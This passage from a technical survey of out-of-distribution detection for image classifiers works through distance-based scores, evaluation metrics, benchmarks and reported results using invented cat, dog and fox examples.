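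SSD goes further and treats the whole training set as a single cluster with one mean, which requires no labels. Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, found that this suits SimCLR, whose classes overlap in the embedding. It makes less sense for SupCon. If ten classes are evenly spread on the sphere, the point halfway between two class centres has only 44% of the centres' squared distance from the overall mean. A fox embedded halfway between cat and dog would therefore score as more familiar than a typical cat, unless its embedding also differed from the training data in a direction along which the known classes hardly vary.

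### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption after a standard check, the Henze-Zirkler test, rejected it for the embeddings of every class. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the Mahalanobis score works badly. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the classes:

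1. Scale the training embeddings to length 1 and store them as z₁ to z_n.
2. Scale the new input's embedding to length 1, giving z*.
3. Compute the distance from z* to every stored embedding and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance, r_k, and use −r_k as the score.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbours are the stored embeddings at the smallest angles.

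With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can make an out-of-distribution input look in-distribution. A larger k requires more training images to be near the input. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

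### An example where the scores disagree

In an invented example, four training photographs of dogs each have an embedding of two numbers. The embeddings are not scaled to length 1, because that would leave only an angle. The two photographs taken from the front lie at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the two taken from the side lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. A new photograph of a fox lies at (0, 0), and a new photograph of a dog, taken from the side, lies at (3, 2).

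| New input | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Third neighbour (k = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox at (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Dog at (3, 2) | 9/9 + 4/1 = 5 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

If the limits set from held-out dogs are a Mahalanobis distance of 4 and a nearest-neighbour distance of 2.5, the Mahalanobis score accepts the fox and rejects the dog, while the nearest-neighbour score does the opposite. The Mahalanobis score gets both wrong because its Gaussian is centred on a gap that contains no dog embeddings.

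In the last column, k exceeds the size of a subgroup. Training included only two dogs seen from the side, so the new dog's third neighbour has to be one seen from the front, and the fox again looks more familiar than the new dog. Likewise, only fifty of the 10,000 photographs show otterhounds, so with k = 200, at least 150 of a new otterhound's neighbours must be other animals.

### Why the embeddings need the same length

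Sun and colleagues' detector wrongly accepted about 99% of foreign images in their ImageNet test when it didn't scale embeddings to length 1, and 38% when it did. The familiar images had longer embeddings than the foreign ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. For example, two dog embeddings that point in the same direction, with lengths 10 and 20, are 10 units apart. A fox embedding of length 5, at 60° to them, is only 8.7 units from the shorter one. After scaling, the distance between the two dog embeddings is 0, and the fox embedding is 1 unit from both.

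Variation in embedding length also causes problems for the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein (2025) observe in *Mahalanobis++* that if a class follows a Gaussian distribution in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all its vectors should have about the same length. In several strong image classifiers, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. In one of these networks, images with short embeddings scored as familiar even when they were not. The detector often fails to flag plain single-colour images because they activate the network only weakly and so have short embeddings.

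Müller and Hein address this by scaling the embeddings to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. In the same network, this roughly halved the mismatch between the variances of individual classes and the shared ones. They report better detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and better results than nearest-neighbour scores. Unequal lengths may therefore have caused some of the trouble that Sun and colleagues attributed to the Gaussian assumption, at least in networks trained with cross-entropy. Unequal lengths cannot explain the whole difference, because SSD already scales its embeddings.

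### What the nearest-neighbour theorem assumes

A small r_k means that k training embeddings crowd into a small region around the input. This gives an estimate of the ID density there:

p̂(z*) = k / (b · n · r_k^(m−1))

where m is the number of dimensions and b is a constant. Sun and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, their detector makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that uses this estimate. A Bayes classifier accepts an input when the probability that it is ID, given its embedding, is high enough, and no rule does better if the probabilities are right.

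To compute that probability, they assume that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the estimated ID density is below a cut-off, and never appear where it is higher. The proof sets this cut-off to match the detector's threshold, so the two rules agree almost by construction. This assumption rules out a fox that the network places among the dogs, so the theorem gives no protection against that case.

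The density estimate may also be poor. The error bound cited in the proof includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which is 0.987 for CIFAR-10 with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512. Halving it with the same k would take 2⁵¹¹ times as many images. Real embeddings probably occupy far fewer than 512 dimensions, which would help, but the bound gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

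### Prototypes, layers and costs

The simplest score is the cosine between the scaled embedding z and the nearest prototype:

S(x) = max_c z · μ_c

If a class has several prototypes, the maximum includes all of them. For vectors of length 1, this score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis score would if every direction had the same variance.

Using one threshold for all prototypes implies that the classes are about equally wide. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the radius that contained 95% of each class's training images in a SupCon embedding of CIFAR-10, and found that the widest class had almost 2.5 times the radius of the tightest. Even so, a single threshold did slightly better than separate ones in most of their comparisons. They suggest that the clusters overlap enough for the differences in width not to matter much. A detector trained with prototypes can also use a different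 scoring method at test time. CIDER, as Müller and Hein describe it, uses nearest neighbours.

A detector can also measure distances at different layers of the network. Sun and colleagues got better results from the embedding than from the projection head's output on every ImageNet test set. Lee and colleagues found that layers well before the embedding often separated out-of-distribution images better than the embedding did. Combining layers requires a weight for each, and Lee and colleagues fitted these weights on validation samples.

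The scores need very different amounts of storage. For ImageNet, a thousand prototypes of 2,048 numbers take about 8 MB, and the Mahalanobis score adds a covariance matrix of about 17 MB. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a lighter score, puts a nearest-neighbour index of the full training set at about 10 GB.

The difference in time is smaller and favours nearest-neighbour search instead. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, classifying an image took about 7 milliseconds, nearest-neighbour search brought the total to about 10, and SSD+ with its Mahalanobis score took 28. One likely reason is that multiplying by the covariance matrix separately for each of the thousand classes takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, while comparing the input with every training image takes 2.6 billion. Transforming the embedding once and reusing the result would cut the number of multiplications for the Mahalanobis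 score to about 6 million.

Searching a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, added no measurable time and detected out-of-distribution images almost as well on average as searching all of them. It may still work less well for rare subgroups, because a small sample can miss them entirely. A 1% sample of the cat-and-dog photographs, for example, would contain an average of 0.5 otterhound photographs, and often none.

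### Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

A threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out images will not accept exactly 95% of future ones. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, handle this as a problem of hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that the new input is ID, and a false alarm is the rejection of an input for which this is true. They compute a conformal p-value from v held-out ID images:

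p = (1 + number of held-out images scoring no higher than the input) / (1 + v)

If the input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all v + 1 scores. With v = 1,000, rejecting inputs with p ≤ 0.05 means rejecting those in the lowest 50 of 1,001 places, so the probability of rejecting an ID input is 50/1,001, just under 5%. This result depends only on the ranking, so it holds for any of the scores above, whether or not the embeddings are Gaussian.

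This 5% is an average over all possible held-out sets. With one particular set, the true rate is above 5% nearly half the time. Reehorst and Schniter use the rate's known distribution, a beta distribution, to choose a stricter threshold. To be 90% sure that the rate is at most 5%, an engineer with 1,000 held-out images should reject only inputs whose scores fall in the lowest 41 of the 1,001 places. With 100 held-out images, only the lowest 2 of 101 places would be rejected, so the detector would reject only about 2% of familiar inputs but would also let more foreign ones through. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so the engineer can choose one after seeing the scores.

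Reehorst and Schniter mainly set out to combine up to 24 scores from contrastive networks. They convert each score to its rank among the training data and then to a z-value, the number of standard deviations from average that rank would be on a bell curve. In their formula, a z-value of −3 contributes −4.5 to the total and +3 contributes only about 0.8, so a score suggesting that an input is in-distribution cannot cancel one suggesting that it is out-of-distribution. The formula wrongly treats the scores as independent, but this does not affect the guarantee, because the p-value is based on the rank of the combined score.

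The guarantee depends on future ID inputs coming from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the detector rejects 5% of familiar pictures overall but 30% of those showing otterhounds. In the district where otterhounds make up a fifth of all pictures, its false-alarm rate rises to about 10%, although every picture shows a cat or a dog.

### Why missed inputs have no such guarantee

Engineers can calculate the false-alarm rate because they have a sample of ID inputs, but they have no such sample of OOD inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states that the detection rate cannot be guaranteed without prior information about the possible OOD distributions. The p-value does not help, because it turns a score into a decision without changing how inputs are ranked, a point that *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes about phishing classifiers.

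Detection rates can differ widely at the same false-alarm rate. Reehorst and Schniter set several CIFAR-10 detectors to reject 5% of familiar images. One trained with SupCon and rotated images rejected 92% of house numbers but only 60% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10. A Mahalanobis detector on a cross-entropy network rejected 4.3% of ImageNet images, slightly less than the 5% of familiar images it rejected.

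*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that, under mild conditions, this problem affects any single score. For each score, there are distributions that differ from the training distribution but produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so a detector set to reject 5% of ID inputs also rejects 5% of inputs from these distributions. This happens because many different pictures share each score, and a new source can change which of them appear without changing how often each score occurs. Some of these sources would be harmless, for example one that supplies only left-facing dogs. But foxes would also pass as often as dogs if the network embedded them exactly as it embeds dogs.

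In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove several more general impossibility theorems, and note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), error-free detection is impossible in general if the same input can come from either distribution, but a detector can be learned if a fixed minimum distance separates all OOD inputs from all ID ones. For the scores in this section, that distance would have to exist in the embedding, and held-out cats and dogs cannot show whether foxes are that far away. Researchers therefore compare detectors by testing them on OOD inputs they choose.

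## How detection performance is measured

Researchers run a detector on a mix of ID and OOD images and summarise its scores in two or three metrics. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on detection, defines these metrics with ID as the positive class. An accepted cat or dog is a true positive, and an accepted fox is a false positive. A rejected dog, which most people would call a false alarm, counts as a false negative.

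### Ten scores worked by hand

The table below shows invented scores that a cat-and-dog detector might give ten test photographs. A higher score means the photograph is more familiar. The last two columns show the share of each group the detector would accept if the threshold λ were set to that row's score.

| Photograph | Source | Score | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
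| Dog | ID | 0.95 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.90 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Cat | ID | 0.85 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Dog | ID | 0.80 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Cat | ID | 0.70 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.60 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Otterhound | ID | 0.50 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Deer | OOD | 0.40 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| Lorry | OOD | 0.20 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| House number | OOD | 0.10 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The true positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

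**AUROC** is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Five ID and five OOD photographs make 25 pairs. The highest-scoring dog scores higher than all five OOD photographs, the next three ID photographs score higher than four each, and the otterhound scores higher than three. The ID photograph therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 (80% in many papers), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

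**FPR95** is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID photographs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so λ is 0.50. At this threshold, the detector also accepts the fox and the wolf, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

The otterhound has a large effect on this result. Without it, the FPR95 would be 20% and the AUROC 0.85. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all pairs, so the two can disagree. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested one network on many OOD sets and reported the best result from 21 detectors on each. One set had a best AUROC of 84.2% and a best FPR95 of 65.0%. Another had a slightly worse AUROC, 83.3%, but a much better FPR95, 48.2%.

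In a test set of realistic size, the AUROC and FPR95 are poor measures of performance on a rare subgroup. If 50 of 10,000 ID photographs show otterhounds, moving all 50 from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by at most 0.005. The FPR95 would probably change little too, because its threshold can reject 500 ID photographs, which could include all 50 of the otterhounds.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each ID photograph, going down the table:

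(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/7) / 5 ≈ 0.79

Some papers also report the reverse, AUPR-Out, which treats OOD as positive and starts from the bottom of the table. Here it is 0.87.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test. With ten copies of every ID photograph, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, but AUPR rises from 0.79 to 0.97 and AUPR-Out falls from 0.87 to 0.68. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) recommends AUPR for unbalanced data for this reason. This dependence helps only if the ratio in the test is roughly the same as in real use, and in most benchmarks the ratio is determined by the sizes of the datasets.

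### Papers that reverse the convention

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of benchmarks, treats OOD as the positive class. This does not change AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it detects 95% of OOD inputs. To detect all five OOD photographs in the table, the detector must reject everything from the fox down, including four of the five ID photographs. FPR95 is then 80% instead of 40% for the same ten scores.

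Some papers mix the conventions of treating in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples as the positive class. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats ID as positive for AUROC but OOD as positive for AUPR in its tables. Winkens and colleagues describe FPR95 in an appendix as the probability that an OOD example is "correctly identified", although their table marks lower values as better. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the metric in the same way.

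### What a benchmark figure means in use

Ming and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 47% for CIDER, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on five OOD sets. Suppose a system with that error rate receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD.

- Of the 9,900 ID inputs, the detector rejects 5%, or 495.
- Of the 100 OOD inputs, it rejects 53 and accepts 47.

About one in ten of the detector's alarms are correct (53 of 548). Even with an FPR95 of zero, a detector would be correct in only one in six alarms (100 of 595), because it would still reject 495 valid inputs. The base rate matters more here than the quality of the detector. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, more than half of the original detector's alarms would be correct (530 of 980).

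The share of OOD inputs among those the system accepts falls from 1% to 0.5%. Whether that is worth 495 wrong rejections depends on the consequences of a rejection. A second look by a radiologist may do little harm compared with a wrong diagnosis, but a driving system that brakes at every alarm would be unusable. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would need a threshold that rejects at most about 0.5% of ID inputs, and FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs it would still catch at that threshold.

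The 47% is also an average of very different results. CIDER's FPR95 was 16% on LSUN and 80% on Places365, although both are datasets of scene photographs. At these rates, CIDER would catch 84 of every 100 OOD inputs from LSUN and 20 of every 100 from Places365.

### Near and far OOD

Because results vary so much with the OOD set, researchers often sort these sets by difficulty. Winkens and colleagues call OOD inputs "near" if they meaningfully resemble the training data and "far" if they are unrelated to it. In their medical example, a patient with an unusual combination of diseases is near-OOD, and an image from a broken sensor is far-OOD. They expect near-OOD inputs to be more common in practice.

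They also propose a measure of nearness, the confusion log probability (CLP). The idea is to train classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together and see how often they mistake one for the other:

1. Combine the datasets and train several classifiers on all the classes. Winkens and colleagues trained five ResNet-34 networks on 486 classes, drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365) and random noise.
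2. Show the networks OOD test images that were not in their training data, and average the five networks' softmax probabilities for each image.
3. For each image, add up the probabilities of all the ID classes.
4. Average these sums over the n OOD test images and take the logarithm.

With c_k(x) for the average probability of class k, the formula is

CLP = log [ (1/n) Σ_x Σ_{k ∈ ID} c_k(x) ]

A value close to 0 means that the networks nearly always misclassify the OOD images as ID classes. Winkens and colleagues computed the CLP for each OOD class and reported the range. The last column below gives their values as probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

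| ID data | OOD data | CLP of the OOD classes | Probability on ID classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.0002% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |

The classes in the second row vary widely in how much they resemble CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which closely resemble the trucks and cars of CIFAR-10, but also oak trees and oranges, which resemble none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Some CIFAR-100 classes are farther from CIFAR-10 than the nearest classes of Places365. Most benchmarks nevertheless label a whole dataset as near or far, so a single average for "near OOD" can hide very different results for different classes.

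A more basic limitation of CLP is that it measures how well networks separate two classes after training on both, whereas a detector for a cat-and-dog classifier has to recognise foxes as OOD without having been trained on them. Networks trained on foxes can learn features that distinguish them, such as coat colour, which the cat-and-dog classifier may not use. A low CLP therefore doesn't guarantee that an OOD class is easy to detect. Winkens and colleagues add that CLP's ordering of very distant datasets is only as reliable as the networks' smallest probabilities.

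### Tuning on the test data

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours k or the weights for different layers. If researchers try several values on the OOD test images and keep the best, they have tuned the detector on data that was supposed to be unseen. Zhang and colleagues found this practice in several well-known papers and warn that it makes results look too good.

Li, Lu and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and measured Mahalanobis distances using only some directions of the embedding, which they selected using the OOD images. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, they also tried the directions chosen for one OOD set on two others, and detection there got worse. The gain came from knowing which OOD images to expect, and this information isn't normally available when a detector is deployed.

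Using OOD examples is legitimate when they will also be available in practice. Sehwag and colleagues describe a version of SSD that uses one to five images from each class of the target OOD set, and report a large improvement. They label this a separate task, "few-shot" detection, so readers can avoid comparing it with detectors that use no OOD examples.

Choosing among detectors after the test has a similar effect. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results from the best of 21 detectors on each OOD set, which suits their aim of showing that a set is hard even for the best detector. An engineer choosing a detector in advance can expect somewhat worse results.

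### The CIFAR and ImageNet suites

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as ID data and other public datasets as OOD data. Zhang and colleagues compared more than a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of OOD sets. Some papers used images with visible resizing artefacts, which a detector can pick up without recognising anything in the picture.

OpenOOD was an attempt to standardise the tests. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near OOD sets as those that differ from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far OOD sets as those that also have an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 uses these datasets:

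| ID data | Near OOD | Far OOD | OOD data for tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet, 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Separate images from OpenImage-O |

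Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also reserved separate ID and OOD images for tuning, 1,000 of each for CIFAR-10. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), among other later papers, follows this protocol. The tuning images show different classes from the test images, which prevents the worst leaks between the two. But they come from the same collections as some of the test sets, so tuning could still adapt a detector to the general look of Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O.

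CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a fairly clean test of semantic shift, because both are subsets of one larger collection and their images look alike. The far sets, such as digits and textures, are less informative because they differ from CIFAR photographs in so many ways that a detector can reject them using differences unrelated to class. CIFAR images are also only 32 × 32 pixels, and results on them often fail to carry over to ImageNet.

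For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to judge which classes are near a thousand others, so they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet partly by construction. The grouping may also depend on the network. For the strong network that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best FPR95 was lower on NINCO, a "near" set (17%), than on Textures, a "far" one (21%). Part of this difference may come from Textures images that show ImageNet classes.

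The older ImageNet OOD sets are generally contaminated with images that belong to ID classes. If 10% of the images in an OOD set are of this kind, a perfect detector will accept about 95% of them as ID and get an FPR95 of about 9.5% instead of 0. Every image in NINCO was checked by hand to avoid this.

OpenOOD remains in use. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension, OpenOOD-VLM, for models that match images to text. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) use the v1.5 datasets and add satellite pictures and textures as ID data, with some classes held back as near OOD. They added these datasets because CLIP, an image-and-text model, already does well on ImageNet-like photographs. Such models also make "OOD" harder to apply, since their enormous training sets may well contain pictures of the supposedly unknown classes.

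### The full-spectrum setting

The standard tests measure only whether a detector rejects the fox, while the full-spectrum setting of OpenOOD v1.5 also measures whether it accepts the cat in snow. According to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the idea came from an earlier set of benchmarks, but these were small and their data was no longer available.

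The OOD sets stay the same, and Zhang and colleagues add three groups of altered ImageNet pictures to the ID test images:

- ImageNet-C contains corrupted pictures, for example with blur or noise. The benchmark samples 10,000 of them evenly from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes.

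Full-spectrum evaluation also penalises a detector for rejecting altered ID images, and most detectors do considerably worse than in the standard setting. The full-spectrum AUROC combines how well a detector separates OOD images from ordinary ID images and from altered ones. If the AUROC against some OOD set is 0.90 for ordinary ID images and 0.60 for altered ones, and there are equally many of each, the full-spectrum AUROC is 0.75. A detector that scores 0.75 on both groups would have the same full-spectrum AUROC.

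The detection scores also don't depend on the predicted label. Accepting the cat in snow counts as correct even if the classifier then labels it a dog, so OpenOOD reports classification accuracy separately. None of the three groups of images added for the full-spectrum test deliberately changes the mix of subgroups within a class, so a good full-spectrum score is not evidence that the system would handle the district full of otterhounds. Researchers test for that with measures such as worst-group accuracy.

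### ImageNet-OOD: new classes without a new look

When an OOD test set comes from a different source than the training images, a detector may be reacting to the source rather than to the new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set meant to separate the two, with 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. The usual thousand ImageNet classes also come from this larger collection, so both sets of images went through the same collection process.

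The difficult part was choosing classes that are definitely new. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky worked as follows:

1. They removed the thousand ID classes and everything above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream, which is an ID class.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies these inconsistently. "Herbivore" is not listed above "cattle", though cattle are herbivores.
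3. They removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a known class. A classifier of dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and for such a classifier a cat is arguably just another animal.
4. They spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes by eye, which excluded pairs such as viola and violin, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

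In the third step, the label determines whether the cat is a case for out-of-distribution detection or for generalisation under subpopulation shift. If the label is "dog", the cat belongs to a new class and the detector should reject it, but if the label is "animal", the cat belongs to an unseen subgroup and the classifier should label it correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compare the situation to subpopulation shift.

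One experiment tested detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no in-distribution data, so a detector that uses it should do no better or worse than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.5, as expected. But the detectors rated blurred ImageNet pictures as less familiar than normal ones, and noisy pictures as more familiar. Evidently a detector can respond to blur and noise even when the network has learned nothing, and ImageNet-OOD seems to contain few such cues.

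ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, such as foxes, and the other cleaning steps removed many of the classes closest to the known ones. The dataset is a good test of whether a detector notices new classes of object when the picture style stays the same, but it leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also compare two definitions of success. In new-class detection, every image of a known class is positive. In failure detection, an image is positive only if the classifier labels it correctly, so the detector should also reject a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog. The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two detection methods. On ImageNet-OOD, using the largest logit scored 0.7 points higher than softmax confidence under the first definition and 2.8 points lower under the second.

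### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unknown classes inside ImageNet

The newest ImageNet benchmark takes its OOD images from mislabelled images in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that had been labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 belonged to a known class, and the remaining 980 were ambiguous.

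These images went through the same selection process as the ID images, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in source. They are also very hard to detect. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as a different breed or a related species, and no combination of network and detector brought the FPR95 below 51%. Unlike ImageNet-OOD, the set includes animals, so it covers cases like the fox.

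With only 655 images, the FPR95 has a margin of error of up to 3.9 percentage points, enough to obscure small differences between detectors but not the gap to the other benchmarks. The selection of images is a larger limitation. People had already mistaken each one for a known class, so the images are unusually deceptive and the 51% probably overstates how often a detector would miss out-of-distribution inputs in ordinary use.

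## What the experiments found

Contrastive training has improved OOD detection most where the OOD images look least like the training data. Images of house numbers and textures became much easier to reject, while new kinds of animal or vehicle from the same photo collection remained hard. The main reported gains combine the effect of the contrastive loss with the effects of larger networks, longer training and better distance scores.

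### New classes from the same collection

In one of the hardest common tests, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD images come from CIFAR-10. Winkens and colleagues reached an AUROC of 78.3% on this test in 2020. They trained a network with SimCLR's label-free loss for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 2,048 images, then added cross-entropy for another 200 epochs. Their detector fitted a separate Gaussian to each class and scored an image by its highest density under any of them.

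They also changed cross-entropy itself by adding label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label at about 90% instead of 100%. With this target, the loss no longer keeps falling as the embeddings get longer, and the embeddings form tighter clusters that a Gaussian fits well.

Without contrastive training or label smoothing, the AUROC was 63.9%. Either one alone raised it to between 72% and 74%, and the two together raised it to 78.3%, a total gain of about 14 points. Adding contrastive training to a network that already had label smoothing accounted for between 4 and 6 of those points.

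The 63.9% was also a weak starting point. Winkens and colleagues list 77.1% for ordinary softmax confidence, which uses no distances. Their method beat that by about one point, but only with a network three times as wide as a standard ResNet-50. At the standard width, it reached 74.2%. They suggest that contrastive training needs the extra capacity to store features that the labels don't require.

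Even at 78.3%, the detector wrongly accepted 82% of the CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold, compared with 93% before the two changes. The scores of individual images also varied between training runs. When Winkens and colleagues ranked each OOD image among the ID images in five runs, an image's rank had an average standard deviation of 19 percentile points.

In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues tested SSD+ on the same pair, using a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon for 500 epochs. They gave the cross-entropy network used in their Mahalanobis baseline the same training budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and score.

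| Training on CIFAR-100 | Score | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | Softmax confidence | 78.0% |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 55.3% |
| Label-free contrastive loss (SSD) | Mahalanobis | 69.6% |
| SupCon (SSD+) | Mahalanobis | 72.1% |
| SupCon (SSD+) | Softmax confidence of a small added classifier | 78.3% |

SupCon was 17 points better than cross-entropy with the Mahalanobis score and 0.3 points better with softmax confidence. Distances in the cross-entropy embedding were close to useless on this pair. Contrastive training fixed much of this problem, but the Mahalanobis score still did worse than the ordinary softmax baseline.

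The main result for SSD+ is an average AUROC of 92.4% over four pairs of datasets. One of the four results, 78.3%, comes from softmax confidence. If the other three come from the Mahalanobis score, as the method's description implies, using that score for all four pairs would give an average of 90.9%. That is below the 91.6% that Sehwag and colleagues list for the method of Winkens and colleagues, although that method used a much wider network.

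The table also shows that labels contributed little to the improvement. The label-free loss accounts for 14 of the 17 points, and SupCon's use of labels accounts for the other 2.5. Still, labels seem to help fairly consistently. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) compared contrastive networks trained with and without labels on both CIFAR datasets, and nearest-neighbour detection was usually better with labels.

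The reverse test, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images as OOD, is easier and shows a clearer gain. In the comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, softmax confidence scored 89.8% and SSD+ scored 93.4%. The network of Winkens and colleagues, which was trained on classes that included cars and trucks, understandably still failed to flag pickup trucks and buses as new.

A few OOD images helped more than any of these changes to the loss. With five images from each CIFAR-10 class, the few-shot version of SSD+ raised the AUROC on the hard pair from 78.3% to 84.1%.

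### House numbers, scenes and textures

Most later studies average their results over several OOD sets from other sources. Sun and colleagues compared two distance scores on networks trained with and without SupCon, and they call the nearest-neighbour score on a SupCon network KNN+. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| ID data | Score | Cross-entropy network | SupCon network |
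| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 37.94% | 16.52% (SSD+) |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 29.15% | 11.07% (KNN+) |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 87.43% | 63.24% (SSD+) |
| ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 54.68% | 38.47% (KNN+) |

Softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 57.67% on CIFAR-10 and 66.95% on ImageNet, so KNN+ was a large improvement on both. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from switching to the SupCon network, which cut the FPR95 by about 20 points, while switching to nearest neighbours cut it by 5 to 9. On ImageNet, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of network.

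Not every score worked well on a good embedding. Sun and colleagues also tried five older outlier detectors on the CIFAR-10 embeddings from SupCon. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Its FPR95 was 40.06%, worse than that of plain nearest neighbours on the cross-entropy network.

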